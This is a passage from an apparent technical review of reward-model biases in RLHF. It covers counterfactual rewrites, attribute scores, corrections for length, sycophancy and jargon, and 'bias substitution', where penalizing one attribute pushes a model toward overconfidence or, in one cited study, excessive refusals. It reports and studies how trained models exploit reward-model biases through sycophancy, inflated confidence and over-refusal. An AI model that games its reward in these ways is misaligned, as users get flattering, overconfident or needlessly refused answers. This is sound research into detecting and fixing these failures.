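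Averaging changes in reward cancels random ups and downs, but counting changed answers does not. Yang and colleagues did find a clear gender bias when they measured the direction of changes in a task about guessing people's occupations. Their baseline would still be a useful addition to RATE. A researcher could compare a confident rewrite of a hedged answer with a paraphrase that stays hedged. Both versions would have gone through the rewriter once, so neither would have the extra polish of a second rewrite. The added month would remain a problem, because only the confident version would have it.

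The most direct remedy is to forbid such additions and check for them. In *VoirDire* (2026), the instruction for shortening texts is to "Keep every fact, number, name and claim" and add nothing new. *DynaCF* (2026), a method for training reward models, discards rewrites that share too few words with the original and, for some kinds of text, those that lose its numbers. Checks like these would catch a rewrite that deleted "1932" but could easily miss one that added "March", since the year is still there and nearly all the words are the same. A better check would list the claims in both rewrites and compare the lists.

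Discarding bad pairs also changes which answers the estimate describes. If the rewriter can make some answers confident only by adding facts, those answers drop out, and the average covers only answers whose confidence could be changed without adding facts. A researcher should report how many pairs failed the check and whether the discarded answers were more often wrong, or on harder subjects, than those kept.

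## What a reward model's separate attribute scores show

Some reward models score a response separately on several named attributes, such as correctness and verbosity, before giving it a reward. These scores seem to make rewriting unnecessary, because a developer can look up which attribute led to a high reward.

ArmoRM, which Reber and colleagues used in testing the double rewrite, works this way. The language model Llama 3 turns the prompt and response into 4,096 numbers, and each of ArmoRM's 19 attribute scores is a different weighted sum of them. A small second network reads only the prompt and decides how much each score should count. The reward is

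R(x, y) = g₁(x)s₁(x, y) + g₂(x)s₂(x, y) + … + g₁₉(x)s₁₉(x, y),

where each s is a score and each g is its weight. Two responses to the same prompt have the same weights, so the difference between their rewards splits exactly into 19 parts. If correctness has a weight of 0.4 and one response scores 0.5 higher on it, correctness accounts for 0.2 of the difference.

This arithmetic divides the reward among scores, and a score with the name "correctness" may respond to other attributes too.

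### How raters' labels shape the scores

ArmoRM learned its scores for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity from the human ratings in HelpSteer. Training pushes each score towards the average rating people would give such a response. With enough data, errors that can't be predicted from the text, such as a rater being more generous on some days, have little effect on the score. But the model can learn any error that depends on the text. If raters give an extra half point for correctness whenever an answer sounds confident, the model will learn to add that half point to its correctness score. If correctness has a weight of 0.4, a confident tone then adds 0.2 to the reward, and the developer's breakdown lists it under correctness.

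A reward model's attribute scores can correlate more strongly with each other than the ratings it learned from. In HelpSteer, helpfulness and correctness ratings correlated at 0.85. If a tenth of the variance in each rating was random error, and the two errors were unrelated, a model that predicted everything except the errors would produce scores that correlated at 0.85/0.9, or about 0.94.

### Correlated scores on correlated responses

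An informal analysis from 2026 used ArmoRM to score 1,600 responses from HH-RLHF, the dataset that Sharma and colleagues used in their regression. ArmoRM gives each response 19 scores, which make 171 pairs, and 25 of those pairs had correlations above 0.7. The correlation was 0.943 for helpfulness and correctness, and 0.773 for complexity and verbosity. The scores formed about five groups. Its conclusion was that the scores are not really separate, and that a developer who gave one of them more weight would also reward the others in its group.

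The correlations alone don't support this conclusion. Suppose one score responds only to confidence and another only to correctness. Most of the 1,000 responses in the earlier example are either confident and correct or hedged and wrong, so the two scores would have a correlation of 0.8. With the same model, the correlation would be zero if the responses were spread evenly over the four combinations.

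A low correlation between two scores doesn't prove that they measure separate attributes. Suppose one score is confidence plus correctness and the other is correctness minus confidence. If confidence and correctness vary equally across the responses, the scores have zero correlation, yet both depend on both attributes.

The conclusion about weights is partly right, though. If helpfulness and correctness are as correlated in the responses a developer can choose from as they are in the sample, rewarding helpfulness will also select correct responses. That would be true even if the scores were perfectly separate.

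The analysis also looked inside the model. The weights that produce the 19 scores point in nearly perpendicular directions, and their overlap explained only 28% of the variation in the correlations. It therefore suggested that Llama 3's representation of text mixes the attributes together. But the covariance between two scores is

cov(sᵢ, sⱼ) = wᵢᵀ Σ wⱼ,

where wᵢ and wⱼ are the two sets of weights and Σ is the covariance of the 4,096 numbers across the responses. Σ depends on the model's representation and also on which responses are in the sample. If most correct answers in the sample are helpful, Σ will link the two attributes even if the representation keeps them apart.

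A better test compares responses that differ mainly in one attribute. The analysis used HelpSteer2 pairs whose human ratings differed by at least two points on one attribute and at most one point on the others. ArmoRM's verbosity score was higher for the more verbose response in 95% of 200 pairs, and its complexity score was higher for the more complex response in 86% of 35 pairs. Each of these scores therefore responds to the attribute in its name. Checking the verbosity score on the complexity pairs would show whether it also responds to complexity.

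The helpfulness and correctness scores did worse, at 67% and 65%, but the problem may be in the pairs. Human ratings of helpfulness and correctness are so similar that if one response in a pair is rated much higher on one attribute but about the same on the other, somebody may just have misjudged it. Several other scores were higher for the more helpful response slightly more often than the helpfulness score was. The best of these reached 72%, a difference of ten pairs, which is weak evidence that the helpfulness score measures the wrong thing.

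### Adding one attribute at a time

In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj and colleagues deliberately changed the responses instead of searching for suitable pairs. They studied length, structure (mainly the use of lists), jargon, sycophancy and vagueness, with 100 questions for each. GPT-4o answered every question, and they used RATE's double rewrite to make one version of each answer with more of the attribute and one with less.

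The study measured skew and miscalibration. Skew is the share of pairs in which a model prefers the version with more of the attribute. Miscalibration is the share in which the model's choice differs from the majority choice of three people. A model's skew should match people's skew, which may be well above or below 50%.

Four reward models trained on the same public data preferred the longer version in 60.1% of pairs on average, while people preferred it in 33.7%. The reward models preferred the version with more jargon in 47.5% of pairs, compared with 20.9% for people. They chose the more structured version in 89.5% of pairs, about as often as people did. Language models acting as judges chose the sycophantic version in roughly 75% to 85% of pairs, compared with about 50% for people. Across the five attributes, the reward models disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of pairs.

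Miscalibration is harder to interpret than skew, because it depends on how often reward models and people each pick a given version. If reward models preferred jargon in 47.5% of pairs and people in 20.9%, and their choices were otherwise unrelated, they would disagree in 49% of pairs. The actual miscalibration was above 50%, so the models predicted people's choices about jargon no better than chance. Miscalibration for structure was only 12.6%, partly because both sides usually picked the structured version. If each had done so at random 89.5% of the time, they would have disagreed in only 19% of pairs.

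The human majority was also unreliable for some attributes. The published agreement figures imply that the three raters were unanimous on only about one in six of the length pairs, even after the researchers dropped ties and three-way splits. Three raters choosing at random between two answers would be unanimous one time in four, although these raters could also vote for a tie, which makes unanimity rarer. People's overall preference for the shorter versions is clear enough, but the majority verdict on any one pair is uncertain, so some of the disagreement about length must be noise in the human verdicts.

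### Whether each rewrite changed only one attribute

The instructions for changing length and the one for adding structure told GPT-4o to change nothing else, but the others asked for broader changes. For example, GPT-4o had to address "a technically proficient audience" when adding jargon and write for non-experts when removing it. People who rejected the jargon may therefore have objected to an answer written for someone else.

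The vagueness instruction changed both breadth and depth by design. It asked for an overview that touched on many aspects of the topic without much detail, while the reverse instruction asked for more depth on a single aspect. A reward model that preferred the vague version might have been responding to its breadth or to its layout. In the example that Bharadwaj and colleagues print, the vague answer has eight labelled points, while the specific one is in ordinary sentences. The same reward models preferred structured responses nine times out of ten, so structure could account for part of their apparent preference for vagueness.

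The definition of sycophancy is also ambiguous. The questions expressed opinions, such as "Isn't modern art just lazy compared to classical techniques?" The rewriter could make an answer sycophantic by validating the user's view, which changes the answer's content, or just by mirroring the user's language, which changes only its style. A preference for the sycophantic version could come from either change.

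The side effects don't undermine the finding that reward models and people often chose differently, because both evaluated the same pairs. If GPT-4o added a useful fact along with the jargon, people could see it too. But the side effects do make it uncertain which attribute explains the difference.

### Teaching a reward model to dislike an attribute

Bharadwaj and colleagues looked for the source of these preferences in 2,500 examples from the reward models' training data. When only one of two responses used a list, people had chosen that response 65.5% of the time. When only one used jargon, they had chosen it 54.4% of the time. Yet people rejected the jargon version in most of the rewritten pairs. Jargon in ordinary responses may come with real expertise, which a rewriter cannot add by replacing words. A reward model trained on ordinary responses could learn to score jargon higher even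 though its raters would dislike jargon on its own.

The proposed fix starts with training pairs in which neither response has the attribute. GPT-4o adds the attribute to the rejected response, and the reward model trains on the new pair with the other response still marked as better. The table shows the percentage-point changes after this training.

| Attribute | Change in skew | Change in miscalibration | 95% interval for miscalibration |
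|---|---|---|---|
| Structure | −10.0 | +4.7 | −5.4 to 14.9 |
| Jargon | −25.8 | −17.0 | −31.1 to −2.9 |
| Length | −15.2 | −3.4 | −17.8 to 11.0 |
| Sycophancy | −7.9 | +3.8 | −11.0 to 18.7 |
| Vagueness | −29.8 | −22.7 | −36.0 to −9.4 |

The repair clearly helped with jargon and vagueness, but scores hardly changed on RewardBench, a standard set of pairs in which one response is known to be better.

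For length, the reward models chose the longer version less often, but their agreement with people barely improved. Assuming no model switched to a longer version, they switched to the shorter one in about 15 pairs out of 100. About 9 of those switches matched people's preferences and 6 went against them. Since people preferred the shorter version in about two thirds of pairs, switching at random would have done roughly as well. The models seem to have learned to give length less weight without learning when it is useful.

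Skew fell for all five attributes, even though the reward models' preference for structure already matched people's and their preference for sycophancy was weaker than people's. It fell because the response with the added attribute always loses in the training pairs. The researchers decided that each attribute was a fault, and the method doesn't measure how much of it people want.

The pairs also train a reward model on the attribute only indirectly. The chosen response was already better than the rejected one before GPT-4o added anything, so the model can often rank the new pair correctly using the differences that were already there. Having people choose between the rejected response with the attribute and the same response without it would address both problems.

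### Building separation into the reward model

ODIN, a 2024 method, gives a reward model two outputs, one for length and one for quality. Training pushes the quality score to be uncorrelated with length, and developers then use only that score. They decide beforehand that length should not count. But if longer responses tend to contain more useful information, a quality score uncorrelated with length must undervalue that information.

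Kim, Oh and Lee (2025), in *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF through a Causal Lens*, try to avoid this by changing length and content separately. They treat a response as a combination of the two and decide that only content should affect the reward. They divide lengths into five ranges and count two responses as equally long if both fall in the same range, and as having the same content if both convey the same meaning.

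GPT-4o-mini produced two sets of rewritten responses. In one, it added or removed filler, repetition and other padding. In the other, it changed the content but kept the length about the same. A small classifier then checked that the meaning had stayed the same or changed as intended, and rejected about 1% of the rewrites.

Kim and colleagues call a pair length-biased if changing a response's length reverses a reward model's choice in more than half of the trials. By this test, 47.4% of 49,861 pairs were biased. They had selected pairs in which the preferred response was longer, so this figure doesn't estimate the rate in preference data generally. The test also depends on the classifier. If shortening a response removed a useful detail, the reward model may have changed its choice because the detail was missing, not because the response was shorter.

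For each biased pair, the researchers shortened the longer response to the length of the other and trained the new reward model to prefer the originally shorter one. They had discarded the human labels, so they based this preference on which response a reward model scored higher at equal length. They also trained the new model to prefer original responses to rewrites of the same length with supposedly worse content, but some of these rewrites are not obviously worse. One technique turns "Studying improves cognitive skills" into "Reading books enhances memory and focus", which is more specific and could be the better answer to some questions.

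The table shows how often a public reward model picked the right response before and after this training. The first four rows are the categories of RewardBench. The last row uses Chatbot Arena pairs in which people preferred a much shorter response.

| Test | Before | After | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 71.8% | 49.1% | 50% |
| Hard chat | 48.5% | 51.0% | 50% |
| Safety | 33.4% | 52.9% | 50% |
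| Reasoning | 42.0% | 49.5% | 50% |
| Shorter response preferred | 24.9% | 49.3% | 50% |

The training removed most of the model's preference for long responses. ODIN, rebuilt on a similar model, did nearly as well on the last test, at 46.3%. But a reward model that ignored both length and content would get about 50% in every row, and all five figures ended up near 50%. Kim and colleagues conclude that they reduced length bias without harming general performance, since the RewardBench average rose from 48.6% to 50.6%. However, 48.6% is about chance, so the model had shown no general ability on this benchmark that training could harm, and it lost the ability it had on ordinary chat. The new rewards can't have been purely random, because language models trained on them won more comparisons at equal length, but the accuracy figures don't show that content replaced length as the basis of the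 scores.

### Letting a language model choose the causal attributes

*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* presents Crome, a method for training reward models that doesn't require developers to list the attributes the model should ignore. For each question, the language model Gemini 2.0 Flash names five attributes that should determine the quality of an answer. It then rewrites a rejected answer to be better on one of them, or a chosen answer to be worse on one, and the reward model learns to prefer the better version.

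The attributes that count as causal depend on the question and on Gemini. When a user asked for a table of two causes of global warming, Gemini listed accuracy, completeness, clarity, format and conciseness. Yet the paper gives format and length as examples of attributes that should not affect the reward. Including format is sensible here because the user asked for a table, but it means that "causal" describes what Gemini lists as necessary for a good answer. Across 50 questions, a second language model's lists shared only about 3.6 of five attributes with Gemini's on average.

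Crome also includes pairs meant to teach the reward model to ignore everything else. It takes two answers to one question, attaches them to an unrelated question, and labels them a tie. Since neither answer is relevant, differences in length or formatting shouldn't matter. But a reward model could fit these pairs by learning to ignore length only when both answers are irrelevant, and still prefer longer answers when both are relevant.

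With a 9-billion-parameter model, Crome nevertheless reached 87.8% accuracy on RewardBench, compared with 81.2% for ordinary training, 82.5% for an earlier method of adding artificial pairs, and 85.0% for Gemini itself. Where the correct response was at least 100 tokens (word fragments) shorter than the wrong one, accuracy rose from 63.5% with ordinary training to 83.2% with Crome. Unlike the models in the previous table, Crome did much better than guessing on these pairs, so it must have been using something other than length to pick the correct response.

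The tie pairs probably account for only part of Crome's improvement over the earlier method. Most of it seems to come from the pairs in which one answer was better on a named attribute. Crome's lead on RewardBench was 3.5 points without the tie pairs and 5.4 with them. On a test of robustness to paraphrasing, typing errors and similar changes, its lead was 9.2 points without them and 8.1 with them.

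The paper acknowledges that those pairs don't isolate single attributes. The researchers checked that the new pairs didn't differ more in length than the original ones, and that the improved answers were no more sycophantic. These checks are useful, but they cover only two of the possible side effects. The benchmark results also don't show that the reward model learned separate effects for accuracy and clarity, because a model that learned to prefer generally better answers would also do well.

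### Letting the training data decide

*Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) does not name any attributes. Its model, CausalRM, divides its internal representation of a response into a "causal" part, which alone determines the reward, and a "non-causal" part. A second predictor is trained to predict people's choices from the non-causal part, while the representation is trained to make those predictions fail. The two parts together must also be enough to reconstruct the original representation, which prevents the model from discarding information.

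This procedure pushes whatever helps predict raters' choices into the causal part, so "causal" here means something close to "predictive of the labels". If raters like long answers, length helps predict their choices, and nothing in the procedure trains the model to exclude it. A penalty on the amount of information in the causal part may remove weak or redundant cues, but it can't distinguish an attribute that raters ought to value from one that merely impresses them.

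CausalRM was more accurate than the best of three other reward models by 1.8 points on mathematics and 1.2 points on dialogue. On datasets unlike the training data, the gains were 2.6 and 1.6 points.

On mathematical solutions, CausalRM's average reward hardly varied with length, while the other models' rewards tended to fall as solutions got longer. This doesn't prove that adding words to a solution would leave CausalRM's reward unchanged, because the test compared different solutions, and longer ones may belong to harder problems or contain more steps that could go wrong.

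For sycophancy, the researchers added the phrase "Sure, here is the response:" to 80% of the chosen responses and 20% of the rejected ones in the training data. They added it at random to 30% of the test responses. On test data like the training data, ordinary reward models lost 11.4 points of accuracy compared with training on clean data, while CausalRM lost 1.7.

That is strong evidence that CausalRM relied less on the phrase. We can infer little about sycophancy from it, because the phrase doesn't express agreement with any of the user's beliefs. The result is also surprising given how the method works. When only one of two training responses had the phrase, that response was chosen 16 times out of 17. The phrase therefore predicted the labels very well and should have ended up in the causal part. Something in the training evidently kept most of it out, but the causal argument for the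 method doesn't explain what.

### What a developer can infer from the scores

A high correctness score predicts that raters like those who supplied the labels would call the response correct. It is good evidence that the response is correct only to the extent that those raters could tell. If two of the model's scores are highly correlated, the developer should first check whether the attributes themselves vary together in the responses.

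A developer learns more from counterfactual tests, provided the tests record every score. For example, the developer could make two kinds of edit and check that each changes only what it should.

| Edit | Change in confidence score | Change in correctness score |
|---|---|---|
| Make the tone confident | +1.0 | +0.5 |
| Correct a mistake | 0 | +1.2 |

Correcting a mistake raises the correctness score by 1.2, as expected, but the first row shows that it also responds to tone. Making a wrong answer sound confident can raise the score almost half as much as correcting the answer. A developer who ran only the second edit would have confirmed that the score measures correctness and missed the effect of tone.

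## What happens when one attribute is removed from a reward

A developer who finds that a reward model overvalues an attribute such as length can subtract that attribute's contribution from the score. But training a language model on the corrected score will still favour everything else that raises it. If confident answers also score well, the trained model may write shorter answers that sound surer than before. *Reward Bias Substitution*, by Max Lamparth and colleagues, is about corrections that push a model from one unwanted attribute towards another, and why the usual tests of reward models can miss them.

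### Subtracting an attribute from the score

To measure how much a reward depends on each attribute, Lamparth and colleagues take a fixed set of responses, the audit distribution, and find the weighted sum of attributes that comes closest to the reward on those responses. The weights are the reward's linear reliance on the attributes:

g = E[ΦΦᵀ]⁻¹ E[ΦR].

Here Φ is the list of a response's attribute values, R is its reward, and E averages over the audit distribution. These are regression coefficients, without a constant term. To correct for length, the developer subtracts its term:

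R′(x, y) = R(x, y) − g_length × length(x, y).

This operation is a projection. If the developer repeats the regression on the same responses, the coefficient for length is zero and the other coefficients are unchanged. This follows from the algebra, so it happens regardless of how well the correction works in training.

As in any regression on existing texts, the length coefficient may include the value of the extra information in longer answers. The coefficient also describes only the audit responses. Suppose a reward rises by 1 point per 100 words up to 300 words and then levels off, and no audit response is longer than 300 words. The regression gives a coefficient of 1 point per 100 words. After the subtraction, length makes no difference up to 300 words, but every further 100 words lowers the reward by 1 point. No one can detect this penalty from the audit responses, but the trained model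 may well write answers longer than 300 words.

A model in training is usually called a policy, and the responses it gives after training against a reward form its policy-induced distribution. Developers test a correction on the audit distribution, but the correction's effects appear in the policy-induced distribution.

### An illustration with length and confidence

Developers usually train a model to maximize its average reward minus a penalty for departing from the starting model. The penalty has a weight, β. The best possible model under this objective gives each response with a probability proportional to

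(the starting model's probability) × exp(R/β).

With β = 1, raising a response's reward by 1 makes it about 2.7 times as likely relative to the others.

Suppose the length and confidence of the starting model's answers each follow a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and their correlation is r. Let the reward be length plus confidence, and let β be 1. Training then shifts the mean of each attribute by its covariance with the reward. Each attribute has a covariance of 1 with itself and r with the other, so both means shift by 1 + r. If the developer removes length from the reward, leaving only confidence, the mean of length still shifts by r, and the mean of confidence shifts by 1.

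| Correlation r | Length, original reward | Length, corrected reward | Confidence, original reward | Confidence, corrected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1 |

A negative correlation between confidence and length is plausible if hedging adds words. With r = −0.5, the correction makes answers shorter but doubles the increase in confidence, from 0.5 to 1. With r = 0.5, the increase in confidence falls from 1.5 to 1. Answers still get longer by 0.5, even though length no longer affects the reward, because confident answers tend to be long.

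This is only an illustration, since real attributes don't follow bell curves and real rewards aren't simple sums. But it shows that the sign of the correlation matters. Removing the length term can make the model more or less confident, and the reward model alone doesn't determine which.

It also casts some doubt on the idea that a correction "redirects" pressure, because confidence adds 1 point to the reward per unit both before and after the correction. When the correlation is negative, the length term keeps confidence lower until the correction removes that effect.

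The idea fits better if the developer rescales the reward. Doubling every reward has the same effect on training as halving β, and removing the length term usually changes how widely the rewards vary. With r = 0.5, their variance falls from 3 to 1. If the developer multiplies the corrected reward by √3 to restore the original spread, confidence grows by 1.73, compared with 1.5 before the correction. In this example, the growth is larger than before the correction at every correlation below 1. Lamparth and colleagues note that rescaling rewards during training is standard practice, and they recommend reporting the spread before and after a correction.

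### The possible outcomes

To classify a correction, Lamparth and colleagues compare a model trained on the original reward with one trained on the corrected reward. They look at how true quality and the spurious attributes other than the target change. They call an attribute spurious if the expected quality of an audit response doesn't depend on it, given the prompt and all the other attributes.

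| True quality | No other spurious attribute changes | Another spurious attribute changes |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Successful mitigation | Contaminated success |
| Stays the same | No effect | Neutral bias substitution |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Harmful bias substitution |

Contaminated success is the outcome easiest to mistake for clean success, because the answers do get better. A developer who measures only quality would not notice that the answers have also become more sycophantic, for example.

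The classification counts any change in another spurious attribute as bias substitution, even a decrease. In the illustration with r = 0.5, the corrected reward produces less confidence than the original. If true quality also fell slightly, this would count as harmful bias substitution, even though the model had become less biased on both attributes. The label fits ordinary usage only when the other attribute moves in the unwanted direction, so a paper that reports substitution should give the direction.

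The outcome can also depend on the choice of audit responses. In one simulation, Lamparth and colleagues used a reward that included the square of the targeted attribute. When they lowered the attribute's mean in the audit responses by 1.5 standard deviations, the attribute's coefficient went from 1.0 to −1.4. Subtracting a negative coefficient rewards the attribute more, and the outcome changed from harmful substitution to contaminated success, although the reward model and the starting model were the same.

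### What an audit cannot show

The impossibility result needs a third attribute. Suppose users want only correctness, and the reward is the sum of length, confidence and correctness. In the starting model's answers, correctness is correlated with length but not with confidence. Removing the length term then changes mean correctness by the negative of that correlation. The table shows four starting models like those in the proof, again with β = 1.

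| Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with correctness | Change in confidence | Change in correctness | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Successful mitigation |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | Contaminated success |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | −0.5 | −0.1 | Harmful substitution |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

The reward, the correction and the audit responses are the same in all four cases. Any score that depends only on the audit responses is therefore also the same, and can't be used to tell the four outcomes apart. Such scores include accuracy at picking the better of two responses, the correlation between reward and length, and even scores that use the true quality of every audit response. Adding more attributes to the audit doesn't help.

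Confidence falls in the harmful substitution row, so this example has the oddity described above. The argument doesn't depend on that oddity, because confidence would rise by 0.5 if the correlation between length and confidence were −0.5.

The proof assumes that training reaches the best possible model and that rewards and attributes are bounded. Lamparth and colleagues ensure the bounds by cutting off the bell curves far from the centre. The proof also requires the audit responses to come from a different distribution than the starting model's. If they came from the starting model and β were known, a developer could estimate the result of training, without running it, by weighting each response by exp(R′/β). The estimate is poor when training favours responses that the starting model rarely gives, because the audit will contain few of them.

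The audit misses the difference between the cases because they differ only in the starting model, which it doesn't test. The result is still relevant because developers often choose a reward model by its benchmark score and then use it with starting models that the benchmark didn't include. But it only proves that audits can fail. Lamparth and colleagues cite an experiment by Wen and colleagues in which reward models' accuracy on RewardBench had a rank correlation of 0.75 with how well they worked for picking the best of several responses, and 0.61 with how well they worked for training. An audit score can therefore help predict which reward model will work better, but it doesn't show what a particular correction will do.

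### What is enough to tell the outcomes apart

Lamparth and colleagues also prove that a developer can identify the outcome by examining responses from both trained models. The developer has to measure the change in true quality and the change in the mean of every spurious attribute other than the target. This is nearly true by definition, since those changes define the outcomes. Its value is in specifying what to measure. It rests on these assumptions:

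- Rewards and attributes are bounded, and no attribute is an exact weighted sum of the others.
- The developer knows the true quality of the responses, and which attributes are spurious.
- For almost every audit response and every attribute, some possible response differs in that attribute and matches in all the others.

The last assumption is close to Woodward's independent fixability, and it fails in the same cases, such as when helpfulness is the sum of correctness and completeness. Then none of the three adds information about quality once the other two are known, so the definition would classify them all as spurious. The framework therefore can't be used to determine whether removing helpfulness from a reward has pushed a model towards correctness until somebody redefines the attributes.

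Lamparth and colleagues recognise a milder version of this problem, which is that a response's length limits how many exclamation marks it can contain. They also accept that length is often informative in itself, and their definition doesn't count it as spurious when it is. A correction for sycophancy that made answers needlessly long might therefore not count as substitution.

### Training with a length penalty

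To see whether substitution happens in practice, Lamparth and colleagues trained Llama 3.2 3B, a small open model, against a reward model from Skywork. For each prompt the model wrote four answers, and training made the higher-scoring ones more likely. The reward was

R′ = R − λ × (number of tokens)/100,

with λ set to 0, 4 or 8, so a penalty of 8 takes 8 points off for every 100 tokens. They did four training runs at each setting.

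| Measure | Starting model | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean length in tokens | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Mean stated confidence | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| MMLU accuracy | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| Correct answers abandoned when the user objected | 65% | 58% | 65% | 60% |

On TriviaQA, the model answered trivia questions in its own words and stated a probability that each answer was right. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam. With the largest penalty, the model wrote shorter answers, stated slightly higher confidence and got far fewer TriviaQA questions right, while its MMLU results held steady. Its stated confidence also became less informative, as the chance that a correct answer had a higher stated probability than a wrong one fell from 72% to 65%.

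Training without a penalty caused none of this, so the penalty was responsible. This comparison is the strongest part of the experiment. The evidence is weaker for Lamparth and colleagues' conclusion that pressure moved from length to confidence. The gap between stated confidence and accuracy widened by 19 points, from 24 to 43, but 15 of those points come from the fall in accuracy and only 4 from the rise in confidence. A reward model that scores confident answers higher could explain the rise in confidence, but it doesn't obviously explain the larger fall in accuracy.

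The mechanism is uncertain too. The proposed explanation is that the penalty discourages hedging and the reward model scores the resulting confidence as quality. But the researchers didn't test whether the reward model's scores depended more on confidence after training. The penalty could also have removed hedges just because they add words, even if the reward model didn't score confident answers higher. The researchers also didn't measure whether the trained model declined to answer more often, though they consider that unlikely to explain the results.

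The researchers trained on general instructions and measured length on similar prompts, but they measured confidence and accuracy on trivia. We therefore don't know whether the answers to the instructions became worse or sounded more confident. The accuracy estimate at the largest penalty is also imprecise, with a 95% interval from 29% to 52%. With 1,000 questions per run, sampling error would be only about 3 points either way, so the four runs must have differed considerably.

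The largest penalty also overcorrected for length. Training without it lengthened answers by only 12 tokens, perhaps because the setup cut them off at 256, while training with it made them 22 tokens shorter than the starting model's. The experiment shows that shortening answers can make them worse in other ways. A correction that only stopped answers from growing might do less harm. At λ = 4, where answers were close to their original length, the changes in confidence and accuracy were small and statistically uncertain.

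An earlier experiment by Miao and colleagues, which Lamparth and colleagues cite, provides some independent support. They applied the same kind of penalty to three 7- and 8-billion-parameter models, using a different reward model. The penalized model's answers still got worse late in training, and the remaining problem was excessive refusals. Miao and colleagues showed examples of this but did not measure it against an unpenalized model. Excessive refusal is almost the opposite of overconfidence, so even if substitution is common, it is hard to predict which problem will replace the penalized one.

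### Testing two published corrections for length

Lamparth and colleagues also tested two existing corrections on five reward models. One, a calibration method, estimates the typical reward at each length and subtracts it. The other comes from *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026), which found persistent biases towards length, sycophancy and overconfidence in strong reward models. This method compares the reward model's internal activity on long and short responses to the same prompt, then removes the direction in which the two differ.

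Llama 3.2 1B wrote 64 responses to each prompt, and the reward model picked the highest-scoring one. On prompts from AlpacaEval, the calibration reduced the average size of the correlation between reward and length from 0.316 to 0.037. The correlation is calculated across responses to all the prompts, whereas the reward model only chooses between responses to the same prompt.

In an invented example, a reward model scores both answers to question A as 2 and both answers to question B as 4, so length does not affect the score within each question.

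| Question | Words | Reward | Corrected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 2 | 1.2 |
| A | 200 | 2 | 0.4 |
| B | 300 | 4 | 1.6 |
| B | 400 | 4 | 0.8 |

Across all four answers, the reward rises by 0.8 per 100 words. Subtracting this trend brings the overall correlation between reward and length to zero, but the shorter answer to each question now gets the higher reward, so the correction has created a bias against length.

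Something similar happened with real reward models. The table shows the correlation between reward and length within prompts. It also shows the length-adjusted rate at which an independent judge preferred the response picked after the correction to the one picked before it.

| Reward model | Correlation before | After calibration | After Fein and colleagues' method | Win rate, calibration | Win rate, Fein and colleagues |
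|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 0.168 | 0.048 | 0.005 | 50.4% | 54.4% |
| Allen 8B | −0.061 | −0.099 | −0.011 | 48.7% | 46.2% |
| Skywork Llama 8B | 0.134 | −0.065 | 0.087 | 50.1% | 51.5% |
| Skywork Qwen 8B | 0.065 | −0.138 | 0.032 | 48.2% | 51.7% |
| Skywork Qwen 0.6B | 0.088 | −0.228 | 0.041 | 51.2% | 51.8% |

After calibration, the four newer reward models all favoured shorter responses, and three of them had a stronger length bias than before. The effect on quality was small, with win rates between 48.2% and 51.2%. On mathematical word problems, calibration cost the Allen model 3.6 points of accuracy and changed the others by less than a point. The method of Fein and colleagues did better on four of the five models, which makes sense because it compares responses to the same prompt. (Three people, including Lamparth and Fein, worked on both papers.)

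These results don't show substitution, because the researchers measured no attribute other than length. They aren't a case of the impossibility result either. The within-prompt correlations come from all 64 candidates, before the reward model picks any, so a better audit of the same responses would have revealed the problem. In practice, developers should measure reliance on length separately within each prompt.

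### Length and sycophancy in eight models

In the illustration, the effect of removing length depended on its correlation with the other attribute. Lamparth and colleagues estimated the direction of this correlation for sycophancy, using 14,375 responses from eight language models. The prompts were posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. Reddit users had judged each of these posters to be at fault. A language model judged whether each response endorsed what the poster had done.

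Among responses to the same post, endorsing ones were on average 124.5 characters shorter (95% interval 108.9 to 140.0), after allowing for differences between models. This is plausible, since telling people they were wrong usually takes explaining. If the same is true of the responses a developer trains on, a length penalty would favour endorsement.

The result depends on how one measures sycophancy. The dataset also has yes-or-no verdicts on the posters, which the models gave in answer to a separate question. Responses from models that cleared the poster were only 15.0 characters shorter, and the interval just includes zero. The two measures agreed for 72.1% of responses. An earlier abstract of the paper reported that the relationship reversed where human and machine judges disagreed, but the current version omits this claim.

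Other evidence suggests the opposite. Lamparth and colleagues cite work by Beigi and colleagues in which a model trained to exploit a reward model's bias toward either verbosity or sycophancy also showed more of the other. The length-penalty experiment found no clear change in sycophancy, but it measured whether the model gave up correct answers under pressure, not whether it endorsed someone's conduct. A developer therefore can't assume that the correlation is positive or negative and has to measure it on the relevant responses, for the relevant kind of sycophancy.

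### Thirty published corrections

Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 works on correcting biases in preference learning, including ODIN, Crome and the method of Kim and colleagues. None of the 30 reported enough to show that its mitigation succeeded by the review's standard.

Five of the works have evidence that quality fell in at least one setting. For two of them, the length corrections just described, the evidence comes from the new tests. In a third, Park and colleagues added a length penalty to a method that trains directly on preferences. At one setting, the share of summaries that a judge preferred to the reference fell from about 56% to about 45%. Bu and colleagues tested a reward model whose training data they had balanced for length. When a judge compared the resulting language model with the uncorrected one, it preferred the corrected model in 25% of comparisons and the uncorrected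 model in 45%. The corrected model's answers averaged 125 tokens, compared with 198 before any reward training, which suggests that the balancing had removed useful length too.

Another twelve works reported better responses after training but didn't track enough other attributes to rule out contaminated success or a hidden loss. The remaining thirteen either trained no model or didn't isolate the effect of the correction on quality.

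This standard is demanding, and most of these works came out before anyone had proposed it. Not meeting it doesn't show that a correction failed. ODIN's models, for example, scored higher than uncorrected ones at the same response length, which is an improvement even if nobody measured their confidence. However, none of the 30 works reviewed measured the confidence expressed in the trained model's responses, even though a length correction is likely to affect it because hedging adds words.

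### Whether to correct a reward anyway

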